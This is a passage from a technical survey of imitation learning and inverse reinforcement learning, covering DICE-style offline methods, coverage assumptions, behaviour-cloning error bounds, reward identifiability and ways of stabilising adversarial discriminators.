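The bound exceeds the true divergence by the difference between the agent's and the buffer's actions, given the same transition. If each transition can result from only one action, the bound equals the true divergence. Zhu and colleagues then replace the last KL term with a larger f-divergence, with f(u) = ½u². This turns part of the objective into a squared error that small batches can estimate without bias. A change of variables like ValueDICE's removes the remaining average over ρ_π.

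OPOLO still collects new data, so its buffer and discriminator keep changing. It also trains a model to infer which action caused each transition, then encourages the agent to take the inferred actions in the expert's states. The argument for this step assumes deterministic transitions and a buffer that covers the expert's transitions. On MuJoCo tasks with four expert trajectories, OPOLO was comparable to the best existing methods in final performance and the amount of interaction it needed.

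DemoDICE works from a fixed log. *CEIL* (2023) gives its objective as minimising

KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) + α KL(ρ_π‖ρ_O), with α > 0.

Substituting the decomposition gives −E_{ρ_π}[r] + (1 + α) KL(ρ_π‖ρ_O), so α strengthens the pull towards the log. The extra pull discourages the agent from going where it has no data, but it also moves the optimum away from the expert. In the one-step example, if there is only one other pair to choose, the agent's best policy is:

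| Weight α | Share of the rare pair |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 16% |
| 1 | 1.6% |

The damage is greatest when the logged behavior differs most from the expert's, so *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* (2023) proposes a looser constraint for highly suboptimal logs.

*Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) divides DemoDICE into three stages: training the discriminator, training a value network and cloning logged actions with different weights. It also presents AdaptDICE, a successor for demonstrations from a different domain. Other recent papers use different kinds of demonstrations. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) combines expert demonstrations with undesirable ones, and *DexDICE* (2026) uses two experts to reconcile safety with performance.

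### SMODICE and the three separate steps

SMODICE shows how the weights for cloning arise. Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching*, designed it to match only the expert's states. It can therefore learn from an expert with a different body, or from examples of successful final states. Training has three steps:

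1. Train a discriminator on expert and logged states, and take R(s) = log(ρ_E(s)/ρ_O(s)) as the reward.
2. Train a value function V by minimising (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)] + E_{ρ_O}[ f*(e(s,a)) ], where e(s,a) = R(s) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s).
3. Clone the logged actions, giving each pair the weight w(s,a) = f*′(e(s,a)).

The second step comes from maximising E_ρ[R] − D_f(ρ‖ρ_O) over valid occupancy measures. Attaching a multiplier V(s) to each state's Bellman flow constraint gives every state-action pair a net value e(s,a). Maximising over ρ with the convex conjugate f* then removes ρ from the objective, leaving only averages over the log and the starting states. The derivative f*′ gives the density ratio between the best ρ and the log, which is the weight in the third step.

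Each step finishes before the next begins, which avoids the alternating updates that destabilise GAIL. The second step is a convex problem if V is a table. Coverage still matters, because the policy cannot clone an action that never appears in the log, whatever the action's value.

Ma and colleagues assume that the log covers the expert's states and call this necessary for imitation to succeed. In a footnote, they add that the assumption isn't needed in practice and only keeps the ratios well defined. The algorithm runs without it because a neural-network discriminator always returns a finite reward. But the agent cannot learn from that reward how to reach a state if the log contains no transition into it.

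Another drawback of matching only states is that SMODICE penalises the agent for departing from logged actions, even when the agent's states match the expert's. SMODICE minimises an upper bound on the state divergence, and this bound exceeds the divergence by the average of KL(π(·|s)‖π_O(·|s)) over the agent's states, where π_O(·|s) is the distribution of logged actions in state s.

Suppose the log comes from the hesitant robot in the corridor, and the penalty is a KL divergence. The bound is then 0.069 for an agent that always goes forward like the expert, but only 0.031 for the hesitant policy. It is lowest, at 0.017, for an agent that goes forward from A 65% of the time. Matching state-action pairs instead gives a weight of 1.1 to each of the expert's three pairs and 0 to waiting, which recovers the expert's policy exactly. The pull toward the logged policy, π_O, matters less if expert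 trajectories supply most of the log's data in the expert's states, because π_O is then close to the expert's policy.

### ReCOIL mixes the log into both sides

*Dual RL* (Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) shows that these methods all maximise a reward minus a divergence from some data distribution, subject to the Bellman flow constraints. The Lagrange multipliers on those constraints form a V function when there is one per state, as in SMODICE and DemoDICE, and a Q function when there is one per state-action pair, as in OPOLO. IQ-Learn, which a later section explains, is the case where the reward is zero and the divergence is measured from the expert's data instead of the log.

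The framework also shows a shared weakness. The reward log(ρ_E/ρ_O) comes from a discriminator, which is hard to train when data are scarce or when the log and the expert barely overlap, and its errors carry over into the policy. ReCOIL avoids this reward by comparing two mixtures:

βρ_π + (1 − β)ρ_O and βρ_E + (1 − β)ρ_O, with 0 < β < 1.

The two mixtures are equal exactly when ρ_π = ρ_E, whatever the log contains. Suppose the expert visits a pair with probability 0.2, the agent visits it with probability 0.1, and the log doesn't contain it. Then ρ_E/ρ_O is infinite, but the ratio of the agent's mixture to the expert's is ½. ValueDICE's replay mixing has the same form, with α = 1 − β. ReCOIL extends this mixing to any f-divergence and to fixed logs.

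With the χ² divergence, f(u) = (u − 1)², ReCOIL trains Q by minimising

β( E_{s∼ρ_O, a∼π}[Q(s,a)] − E_{ρ_E}[Q(s,a)] ) + ¼ E_mix[ (γQ(s′,π) − Q(s,a))² ],

where the last average is over the mixture of expert and logged pairs. The first part raises Q on expert pairs and lowers it on the agent's actions in logged states. The squared term makes Q consistent from one step to the next, so high values spread back along logged paths that lead to the expert's states.

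The practical algorithm differs from this formula. Q can grow without limit on expert pairs if unconstrained, so Sikchi and colleagues pull it towards a fixed maximum of 200. To avoid overestimating actions outside the data, they also estimate the best value in each state from recorded actions only. They train the final policy by weighted cloning, as in SMODICE.

The ReCOIL experiments used logs from D4RL, a public collection of data for offline learning, with one expert demonstration and seven runs per task. The locomotion logs contained about a million transitions from a random or half-trained policy, plus either 30 or up to 200 expert trajectories. The table shows results for logs with 30 expert trajectories. Its last two rows are tasks for a simulated robot hand, with logs from people or from a policy trained to imitate them.

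| Task and main source of the log | Cloning the whole log | SMODICE | ReCOIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random policy | 3.0 | 60.1 | 97.9 | 111.3 |
| HalfCheetah, random policy | 2.2 | 2.3 | 76.9 | 88.8 |
| Walker, random policy | 0.7 | 107.2 | 83.2 | 106.9 |
| Ant, random policy | 35.4 | −6.1 | 67.1 | 130.8 |
| Hammer, cloned policy | 5.5 | 0.2 | 95.8 | 125.7 |
| Hammer, people | 122.6 | −0.1 | 125.2 | 125.7 |

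ReCOIL did best on most tasks, with a large advantage on the hand tasks. When the data came from people, however, behavior cloning on the whole log did almost as well. SMODICE reached expert level on Walker, but ReCOIL did not.

Every log in these experiments contained expert trajectories, so the experiments do not test learning without coverage. If each trajectory lasts 1,000 steps, 30 of them make up about 3% of a locomotion log, so ρ_E/ρ_O is at most about 34. With 200 expert trajectories in the random logs, SMODICE and ReCOIL performed about equally well, and both scored 80 on HalfCheetah. With 30, SMODICE's HalfCheetah score fell to 2. The log still covered the expert, so SMODICE probably failed because it had too few examples to estimate the ratio well.

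The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of removing the discriminator, because ReCOIL differs from SMODICE in its value estimates and its limit on Q. The researchers also tuned one of ReCOIL's settings for each environment but used published settings for SMODICE.

### What a log leaves out

Sikchi and colleagues describe ReCOIL as learning from arbitrary data without the coverage assumption. It removes the condition that made the objective undefined, but the agent still needs information about the effects of its actions.

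Suppose going forward from A has a 10% chance of sliding the robot into a side cell, D. A single demonstration has a 90% chance of containing no slide, and the log has no transitions out of D. In one version of the corridor, turning left in D leads back to A and turning right leads nowhere, while in another the directions are swapped. The data are identical in both versions, so any algorithm produces the same policy for both, whatever divergence it uses and whether or not it has a discriminator. In at least one version, that policy chooses the wrong direction in D at least half the time.

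Small experiments by Sikchi and colleagues support this. They used ReCOIL to estimate which states a known policy visits. When the log covered the policy, the estimate was perfect. In a grid where most logged data lay near the start, ReCOIL made errors but did better than SMODICE and IQ-Learn. Their performance guarantee likewise compares ReCOIL only with policies that stay almost entirely within the combined support of the expert and the log.

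### MILO and pessimism

MILO, which Chang and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses the log to learn a model of the environment. It fits several transition models and measures how much they disagree about each pair. The agent then practises inside the learned model, which supplies as many samples of its current behaviour as it needs, while an adversary looks for costs that separate it from the expert. The objective has the form

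min_π max_c { E_{ρ̂_π}[ c(s,a) + b(s,a) ] − E_{ρ_E}[ c(s,a) ] },

where ρ̂_π is the agent's occupancy measure in the model and c is a bounded cost. The penalty b is large where the models disagree, which usually means that the log has little data there. This is a form of pessimism, since the agent treats uncertain outcomes as bad ones.

If b is at least as large as the harm that model errors could cause, a policy's penalised cost in the model is never lower than its real cost. The expert is one of the policies the agent could choose, so the agent's shortfall depends mainly on the penalty along the expert's path, E_{ρ_E}[b]. With a concentrability coefficient C for the expert relative to the log,

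E_{ρ_E}[b] ≤ C · E_{ρ_O}[b].

If C is 200 and the average penalty on the log is 0.0001, the average penalty on the expert's path is at most 0.02. The log therefore needs only partial coverage, meaning that it must cover the expert but can omit the many bad behaviours the agent might have tried.

*A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) makes the same distinction for offline reinforcement learning with known rewards. All-policy coverage requires data on everything any policy could reach, which in Go is almost every state-action pair, while single-policy coverage requires data only on what one good policy visits.

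Pessimism does not supply the missing transitions either. If robots in the log slide into D but never leave it, the models will tend to disagree about D, so the penalty there will be high. If the penalty is large enough, the best policy is to wait in A, and the robot avoids acting on a guess but never reaches the charger.

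## What the guarantees assume about coverage

An agent can copy an expert's behaviour without learning what the expert was trying to achieve. Copying behaviour and recovering a reward have different data requirements, because the copied behaviour only has to work in the environment where the expert gave its demonstrations, while a recovered reward is most useful in other environments, where the agent may reach states the expert never visited.

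### How the loss grows with the length of the task

The classical argument against behavioural cloning is a short calculation that Ross and Bagnell published in 2010. Suppose a task has T steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each, and the cloned agent picks a wrong action with probability ε in each of the expert's states. Its first mistake comes at step t with probability at most ε, and in the worst case it earns nothing from then on. The expected loss is therefore at most

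ε (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

With ε = 0.001, the bound is about 5 for a task of 100 steps and 20 for a task of 200 steps. Ross and Bagnell also showed that the loss can grow this fast, even with only three states.

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) treats cloning and distribution matching as games against a discriminator. In matching, the discriminator compares the agent's trajectories with the expert's, while in cloning it compares only their actions in the expert's states. If the discriminator can find an average difference of at most ε per step, then over T steps the agent's total reward can fall short of the expert's by on the order of εT under matching and εT² under cloning.

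Their example is a walk along a cliff, where one wrong action leaves the agent at the bottom for the rest of the task. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, a fall at the first step counts as 100 steps of unusual behaviour under matching, so the agent can fall there with probability at most 0.1%, for an expected loss of 0.1. Under cloning, the same fall counts as one wrong action in 100 steps, so the agent can fall with probability 10%, for an expected loss of 10.

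The comparison holds ε fixed, so it doesn't account for how hard each game is to solve. On the cliff, an agent that errs with probability ε at every step loses on the order of εT², whatever method trained it. A matching agent must therefore reduce its error rate to about ε/T per step before the difference measured by the discriminator falls to ε. Swamy and colleagues warn that this can be hard in practice. The agent may also face the exponential search described earlier, which can be shortened by restarting the agent in expert states.

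Another family of methods, which includes DAgger, queries the expert for the right action in the states the agent visits. The loss is at most on the order of κεT, where κ is the most return that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover in one step, κ is about 1. On the cliff, κ is about T, so the bound is again quadratic in T.

The gap between cloning and adversarial imitation is smaller when measured by the number of demonstrations needed instead of by the error at a fixed ε. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) lists the known results for deterministic experts and finite state spaces. If the expert may follow a different rule at every step, cloning needs on the order of |S|T²/ε demonstrations to come within ε of the expert's return, where |S| is the number of states.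 No method that learns from demonstrations alone can improve on that rate. An adversarial method from Xu and colleagues (2023) needs |S|T^1.5/ε, plus interaction with the environment. For 100 steps, that is 10 times fewer demonstrations, ignoring constants and logarithms, while εT and εT² differ by a factor of 100.

### When cloning avoids the quadratic penalty

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the loss from ordinary cloning often grows only linearly with the length of the task. Their proof measures disagreement over whole trajectories instead of single steps. Suppose a deterministic expert performs the task while the agent names the action it would take at each step, and let p be the probability that they disagree at least once. If the agent performs the task and the expert names the actions, p is the same, because both pass through the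 same states until they first disagree. The agent therefore loses at most pR, where R is the largest possible total reward, and the bound has no extra term for the shift from the expert's states to the agent's.

The classical calculation adds up the mistakes at every step as if each one ruined a different trajectory, so it counts the same loss many times when mistakes cluster in a few trajectories. When mistakes are spread out, p is small only if the error rate at each step is small.

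Cloning controls p because maximising the sum of log π(a|s) is maximum-likelihood estimation of the whole trajectory distribution: the transition probabilities do not depend on the policy and drop out. Suppose there are n demonstrations and |Π| candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, this is 8.5% of R, for a task of any length.

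The loss can still depend on the length T through R and |Π|. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, then R = T. Most practical agents use the same network at every step, so |Π| does not depend on T and the loss grows linearly with T. If each step has its own policy, log|Π| grows in proportion to T and the loss grows quadratically, which is consistent with the |S|T² result above.

Foster and colleagues also built a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every algorithm can lose on the order of T/n, even if it knows the transitions, it can question the expert, and mistakes are easy to undo. So no adversarial or interactive method can beat cloning's rate on every problem of this kind, though some may beat it on particular problems.

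Experts whose actions are partly random are harder to copy. The main term of the bound becomes √(σ² log|Π| / n), where σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect its return. If an expert sometimes passes a tree on the left and sometimes on the right, and both ways are equally good, that choice adds nothing to σ². In the worst case, σ is proportional to T, and the number of demonstrations must grow as T², even with interactive methods.

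In experiments on the simulated Walker and the Atari game BeamRider, with rewards rescaled for length, longer tasks did not increase the cloned agent's loss. The theory assumes that the policy class contains the expert's policy or a close approximation of it, but does not assume that the expert's data cover the states the agent will visit.

### Two ways to fit a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning now has a comparable guarantee. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study two losses for a candidate reward r, both with an entropy bonus of weight β. The min-max loss, the basis of maximum causal entropy and GAIL, is J*(r) minus the average return of the demonstrations, where J*(r) is the highest return plus entropy bonus that any policy can achieve under r. The likelihood loss measures how improbable the expert's actions are under π_r, the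 policy that achieves J*(r).

By the soft Bellman equations, β log π_r(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Adding this up along a trajectory gives

−β Σ_t log π_r(a_t|s_t) = J*(r) − Σ_t r(s_t,a_t) + Σ_t δ_t,

where δ_t = V(s_{t+1}) − E[V(s_{t+1}) | s_t,a_t] is the luck in each transition, including the draw of the starting state. Luck averages to zero over the true distribution, so with unlimited data the two losses are the same up to the factor β. If nothing in the environment is random, δ_t is always zero and they agree on any dataset.

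With random transitions and finite data they can disagree. Take the gamble from the section on maximum entropy, where the safe action pays 1 and the gamble wins with probability 0.1, but now the reward for winning, w, is unknown. In 100 demonstrations, the expert gambles 40 times, so it should win about 4. With β = 1, the estimates are:

| Wins observed | w from likelihood | w from min-max loss |
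|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.9 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 10 |

The likelihood depends only on the expert's choices. The min-max loss matches the number of wins, so one extra lucky win makes the expert appear to value winning more. However, the min-max loss has a computational advantage when transitions are random, because it stays convex in r while the likelihood loss generally does not. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and practical to compute in that case.

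They also prove that cloning is a case of min-max inverse reinforcement learning, with β log π(a|s) as the reward. Every V is then zero, so luck in the transitions has no effect and the two problems agree on any dataset, even when transitions are random.

### The 1/n rate and what it needs

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study rewards of the form θ·φ(s,a), with d known features and unknown weights θ. They prove that the KL divergence from the expert's trajectories to the agent's approaches the lowest value the reward class allows, and that the remaining gap shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier analyses gave 1/√n. At the new rate, cutting the gap tenfold takes ten times as many demonstrations instead of a hundred times as many. If transitions are deterministic and one of the rewards explains the expert exactly, the expected divergence approaches d/(2n), which is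 0.01 for 20 features and 1,000 demonstrations.

The faster rate comes from the shape of the loss, J*(θ) minus θ times the expert's average features. The demonstrations affect only the second term, which is linear in θ. Sampling error of size 1/√n therefore adds a small linear term to a bowl-shaped loss, which moves its minimum by a distance of order 1/√n. Near the minimum, the excess loss grows with the square of that distance, which gives a rate of 1/n. Most of the proof shows that the loss's curvature cannot change too quickly.

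Curvature also explains why the demonstrations don't have to cover every state. Curvature measures how strongly a change in the weights changes the agent's trajectories. A weight that matters only in rarely visited states has little curvature, so the data determine it poorly, but an error in it also does little harm in the same environment. The theorem requires some curvature in every direction of θ, although Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that one can remove the directions that have none. If the curvature is very weak, the 1/n rate takes effect only with more demonstrations.

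This theorem makes several assumptions that don't hold for GAIL as people use it. It assumes that the reward is linear in fixed features, but GAIL's discriminator is a neural network. It also requires a positive entropy weight, which Ho and Ermon set to zero for most tasks. Finally, it assumes the loss is minimised exactly, and computing J*(θ) means solving a planning problem for each θ.

Cloning with a d-dimensional log-linear policy class also achieves a rate of d/n under comparable conditions, so the rate alone does not favour inverse reinforcement learning. The choice between them depends on whether the expert's reward or its policy is simpler to describe.

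### What interaction and pretraining add

MB-AIL, the algorithm of Li and colleagues, learns the reward and the environment separately. In each round it runs the current policy, updates an adversarial reward, and keeps every transition model that fits the observed transitions nearly as well as the best one. It then picks the policy and model that together have the highest predicted return. This optimism is the opposite of MILO's pessimism, and it suits an agent that can test the chosen model in the environment.

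If the total reward is at most 1, MB-AIL comes within ε of the expert with roughly

- σ_E² log|𝓡| / ε² demonstrations, where 𝓡 is the set of candidate rewards and σ_E² is the variance of the expert's return;
- σ² d_E log|𝓟| / ε² rounds of interaction, where 𝓟 is the set of candidate models, σ² is a variance of returns and d_E measures how many different surprises exploration can meet.

These are called second-order bounds because they shrink as the variance of the return falls. The corresponding bound for cloning has log|Π| in place of log|𝓡|. With 2⁵⁰ candidate policies and 1,000 candidate rewards, the logarithms are 35 and 7, so interaction could cut the number of demonstrations about fivefold. The demonstrations don't have to cover the states the agent visits, because the agent collects that data itself. However, 𝓡 and 𝓟 must contain the truth, and the optimistic planning step may be hard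 to compute.

Li and colleagues prove a matching lower bound on interaction, but it contains the factor e^(−N) for N demonstrations. At N = 10 this factor is about 0.00005, so their claim that the amount of interaction is optimal applies only when demonstrations are very scarce.

Ho and Ermon expected that starting from a cloned policy would also reduce the interaction needed, but several later studies found little benefit. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, attribute this to the reward. Their bound on the agent's loss has one term for errors in the initial policy and another for errors in the initial reward. Cloning reduces the first term, but training with a randomly initialised reward can immediately make a good policy worse.

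Their method, CoPT-AIL, uses the cloned policy twice, once as the initial policy and once as the initial reward, log π(a|s). For an expert that is optimal with an entropy bonus, the exact log π_E(a|s) is the true reward plus potential-based shaping, which leaves differences in return between policies unchanged. After K rounds and with n demonstrations, the remaining reward error is at most on the order of

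C |S||A| T² / (Kn), where C = max ρ_clone(s) / ρ_E(s),

taken over all states and time steps. C is a concentrability coefficient, finite only if the expert covers the cloned agent. Xu and colleagues argue that drift does little damage to the pretrained reward, because it scores one action at a time. Their own bound is less reassuring, since C grows as the clone drifts.

In tests on eight simulated control tasks, with three random seeds each, CoPT-AIL learned at least as fast as the best earlier methods. Agents with only a pretrained policy learned about as fast as those with no pretraining. The theory covers finite state spaces, not the neural networks used in these tests.

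### Why behaviour leaves the reward undetermined

A good copy can still come with a wrong reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described every reward that explains a given policy under entropy regularisation. With β = 1, rearranging the soft Bellman equations gives

r(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

and any function v will do. This is the freedom of potential-based shaping from the first section, one number for each state.

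Demonstrations also can't determine the reward in states that nobody can reach. Suppose a locked door keeps the corridor robot out of a side room. A reward of +10 in the room leads to the same behaviour as a reward of −10. Once someone opens the door, an agent trained on the first reward heads into the room, while one trained on the second avoids it. A reachable state that the demonstrations miss causes a similar problem, but more data can solve it.

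A second expert with the same reward in a different environment can remove the freedom in v. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping. The reward remains ambiguous if some non-trivial shaping in the first environment changes it in exactly the same way as some shaping in the second:

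v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[v₁(s′)] = v₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[v₂(s′)] for every s and a.

The environments can differ in their transitions or only in their discount factors. Suppose two experts in the corridor have different discount factors and both sometimes wait. Waiting in a cell requires (1 − γ₁)v₁ = (1 − γ₂)v₂ there. Going forward from A to B requires v₁(A) − v₂(A) = γ₁v₁(B) − γ₂v₂(B). Together, these equations give v₁(A) = v₁(B), and the same argument applies to B and C. So v₁ and v₂ must be constant across the cells, and the two experts identify the reward up to a constant. If the robot can only go forward, the waiting equations for A and B disappear and the ambiguity remains.

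### Coverage for transfer

When a reward is learned from two experts, how well it transfers depends on how much their environments differ. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measured this difference with principal angles, which compare the directions of reward that each environment leaves undetermined. If the angles are small, the second expert's demonstrations resolve little of the ambiguity left by the first's. A reward learned from two experts in sufficiently different environments transfers to any transition probabilities, while a reward learned from one expert is guaranteed to transfer only to small changes in them. These results assume that the demonstrations cover the state space uniformly.

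*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and lets the algorithm choose where the expert demonstrates. The algorithm first cycles through the available environments, then picks the one that would reveal most about the poorly determined reward weights. With linear rewards, the loss in any of these environments falls as 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. In a new environment, the loss has an extra term for reward directions that none of the available environments reveals, and more demonstrations from them don't reduce it.

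The experiment used random environments with 20 states, with 100 demonstrations from a training set of ten environments. The training environments differed from one another by either similar or very uneven amounts. The table shows the worst loss over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no initial cycle | 2.9 | 12.6 |
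| Active choice, with initial cycle | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Inverse RL in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Cloning in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| GAIL's reward from one environment | 26.6 | 96.1 |

A reward learned from one environment transferred worse than a cloned policy, so learning a reward is no advantage without enough variety in the environments. In a separate test, the algorithm often chose mazes with no route to a goal. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, and this showed that the reachable cells were all equally rewarding.

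Variety can also come from the experts. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) pools many experts who have different rewards but share an environment. It assumes that each expert's log action probabilities, relative to a reference action, combine a few shared patterns. One expert can then miss a state as long as other experts visit it and differ enough from one another. For example, if every commuter who uses a station weighs speed against cost in the same way, their choices there reveal only that one combination. Tran and colleagues also assume that the average reward in each state is known, which removes the freedom in v.

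In a simulated recommender system, the pooled method's return stayed flat as agents spent more time in states missing from their own expert's data. Two methods without pooling lost about 17 percentage points for every extra 10% of time spent in those states.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) studies learning from several imperfect experts, each with a stated limit on how far it falls short of optimal. The method keeps every reward function consistent with all the limits. A new expert is guaranteed to rule out more reward functions if its limit is below the share of time it spends in new state-action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already seen. If 100 pairs have been seen and the new expert spends 20% of its time in new ones, the guarantee requires a limit below 0.002, on a scale where all rewards sum to one. A poor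 expert may therefore rule out nothing even when it visits new pairs.

### Which claims about coverage hold

"Imitation needs coverage" can mean several things, and they do not have the same standing.

| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations cannot determine the reward in states that nobody can reach | Theorem, unless the reward model ties those states to others | Any reward there explains the same behaviour |
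| Without interaction, an agent cannot reliably learn to return from a state if no data show how | Theorem, unless other assumptions fill the gap | Two environments can produce the same data and need opposite actions |
| The expert must cover the agent | Specific to some methods | ValueDICE's derivation and CoPT-AIL's bound need it; the guarantees for cloning and MB-AIL do not |
| The agent must cover the expert throughout training | Specific to one proof | Zhang and colleagues assume it for GAIL with wide neural networks |
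| A fixed log must cover the expert | Specific to methods that rely on the log | Cloning can succeed from demonstrations alone |
| Cloning's loss must grow with the square of the task length | False in general | It grows linearly for a deterministic expert if one policy from a suitable class serves every step |
| Inverse reinforcement learning needs demonstrations of every state | False in general | Imitation in the same environment tolerates errors in rarely visited states, and transfer needs only the reward directions that matter in the new environment |

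## Making discriminator training more stable

Researchers have tried to stabilise adversarial imitation by changing the discriminator, the distance it estimates, the formula that turns its output into a reward, and the schedule of updates.

### Limiting the discriminator's slope

A discriminator that has memorised the demonstrations can output nearly 1 at a recorded expert pair and nearly 0 a short distance away. A gradient penalty discourages such cliffs by adding a term to the discriminator's loss:

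λ E[ (‖∇D(s,a)‖ − k)² ]

Here ∇D is the slope of the output with respect to the state and action, k is the target slope and λ sets the penalty's strength. The usual version averages the penalty over random points on straight lines between expert and agent samples. A function whose slope never exceeds k is k-Lipschitz, so moving its input by a distance d changes its output by at most kd. With k = 1, the outputs for two steering angles 0.05 radians apart can differ by at most 0.05, which keeps the discriminator from separating them almost perfectly. But the limit depends on the units. In degrees, the same angles are 2.9 apart, and the constraint no longer has any effect.

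The target slope k also affects whether the agent and discriminator oscillate instead of converging. In Mescheder and colleagues' tiny GAN, the expert always steers at 0, the agent steers at θ and the discriminator's score has slope ψ. A penalty with k = 0 pulls ψ towards 0, which adds the damping that training otherwise lacks. With k = 1, the penalty pulls ψ towards 1 or −1, so the discriminator keeps pushing the agent even when it already steers at 0. Mescheder and colleagues proved that penalties with k = 0 restore local convergence and that a Wasserstein GAN with k = 1 does not always converge.

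Spectral normalisation limits the discriminator's slope by rescaling the network's weights. The largest singular value of a layer's weight matrix is the most the layer can stretch any input, so dividing the matrix by this value caps the stretch at 1. Common activation functions do not stretch distances either, so the whole network becomes 1-Lipschitz everywhere, not only at sampled points. The cap can be too tight if the discriminator's output must change sharply in response to a small change in the input.

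Adding noise to the discriminator's inputs addresses a different problem, the lack of overlap between expert and agent. Suppose the expert's position is always 0 and the agent's is always 1. If we add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to both, the ideal logit at the agent's position is −1/(2σ²). With σ = 0.1 this is −50, and GAIL's reward is practically zero. With σ = 1 it is −0.5, so D is 0.38 and the reward rises smoothly towards the expert. Hausman and colleagues found that Gaussian noise helped most among the remedies they considered for a flat reward. They reduced the noise as the agent improved, because it also hides differences smaller than σ. NEAR, described earlier, uses noise in a similar way but without a discriminator.

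### Why off-policy GAIL may need a smooth reward

DAC and other off-policy methods learn a value function Q by bootstrapping: they compute each training target partly from Q's own estimate for the next step. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, argue that bootstrapping makes a smooth reward necessary. An overfitted discriminator creates narrow peaks in the reward. When a method sums rewards over a whole trajectory, one peak makes little difference to the total. But bootstrapping copies the peak into Q, and the policy then overfits to it.

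A short calculation connects the two slopes. Suppose that the environment and policy are deterministic, that the reward is δ-Lipschitz, and that one step can enlarge a small difference between two state-action pairs by at most a factor L. After t steps, the rewards differ by at most δLᵗ times the original difference. Adding the discounted rewards gives

slope of Q ≤ δ Σ_t (γL)ᵗ = δ/(1 − γL), if γL < 1.

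With γ = 0.99 and L = 1, Q can be 100 times as steep as the reward. With L = 1.02, the sum diverges, so it no longer gives a bound. Blondé and colleagues call this growth compounding variations. Their published bound is tighter than this one, but its proof applies the triangle inequality to squared lengths, which is not valid in general.

The calculation shows that a smooth reward can keep Q smooth, but it doesn't show that imitation fails without one. The evidence for that comes from experiments, where off-policy agents trained without a gradient penalty earned almost no reward. Spectral normalisation and noisy expert labels helped somewhat but left agents far below the expert. With the penalty, agents came close to the expert, and the penalty worked about equally well whether it pulled slopes towards k or only discouraged slopes above k.

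On-policy GAIL did not depend on the penalty in the same way. The penalty slowed learning on Ant and HalfCheetah but sped it up on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid. This fits the explanation that bootstrapping causes the problem. The off-policy agents already used target smoothing, which adds noise to the actions in Q's targets. Blondé and colleagues show that a small amount of this noise acts roughly like a gradient penalty on Q, but target smoothing was not enough without a smooth reward.

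### Wasserstein distance and other integral probability metrics

Changing the distance can remove the flat regions that arise when expert and agent visit separate states. An integral probability metric has the form

max_{T∈F} { E_{ρ_E}[T] − E_{ρ_π}[T] },

where F is a set of allowed test functions and T serves as the agent's reward. Weighted sums of fixed features, with a limit on the weights, give the feature matching of Abbeel and Ng. Functions with values between −½ and ½ give total variation. The 1-Lipschitz functions give the Wasserstein distance, by a result called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. Some limit on T is essential, because otherwise doubling T would always double the gap.

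In the earlier example, the agent's positions lie between 0 and 1 and the expert's between 10 and 11. The best T for total variation is a step function that has the same value at every position the agent visits. If T must be 1-Lipschitz, it cannot jump, and the best choice is T(x) = x, which rises steadily from the agent's positions to the expert's. The agent therefore earns 0.8 more at position 0.9 than at position 0.1, even though it has never been near the expert's positions.

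The reward rises as the agent gets closer to the expert in the chosen coordinates, but distance in those coordinates may differ from the distance the agent has to travel. If a wall separates the agent from the expert, the reward falls when the agent moves away from the expert to go around the wall. Rescaling one coordinate also changes which behaviour counts as close to the expert's.

Training is still a min-max game. In the tiny GAN above, with T(x) = ψx and ψ between −1 and 1, the objective is −ψθ, which is the game xy with the sign flipped. Even with a fully trained discriminator, the agent does not settle. The discriminator's slope is −1 when θ is positive and +1 when θ is negative, so an agent with a fixed step size jumps back and forth across the solution.

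The original Wasserstein GAN limited the discriminator's slope by clipping its weights, but clipping limits the slope only loosely and can make optimisation harder. Gradient penalties were introduced to replace clipping. Blondé and colleagues kept GAIL's classification loss because large GAN studies had not found the Wasserstein version consistently better, and the penalty had also improved ordinary GANs. Limiting the slope may therefore matter more than which of the two distances the discriminator estimates.

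### A reward formula found by search

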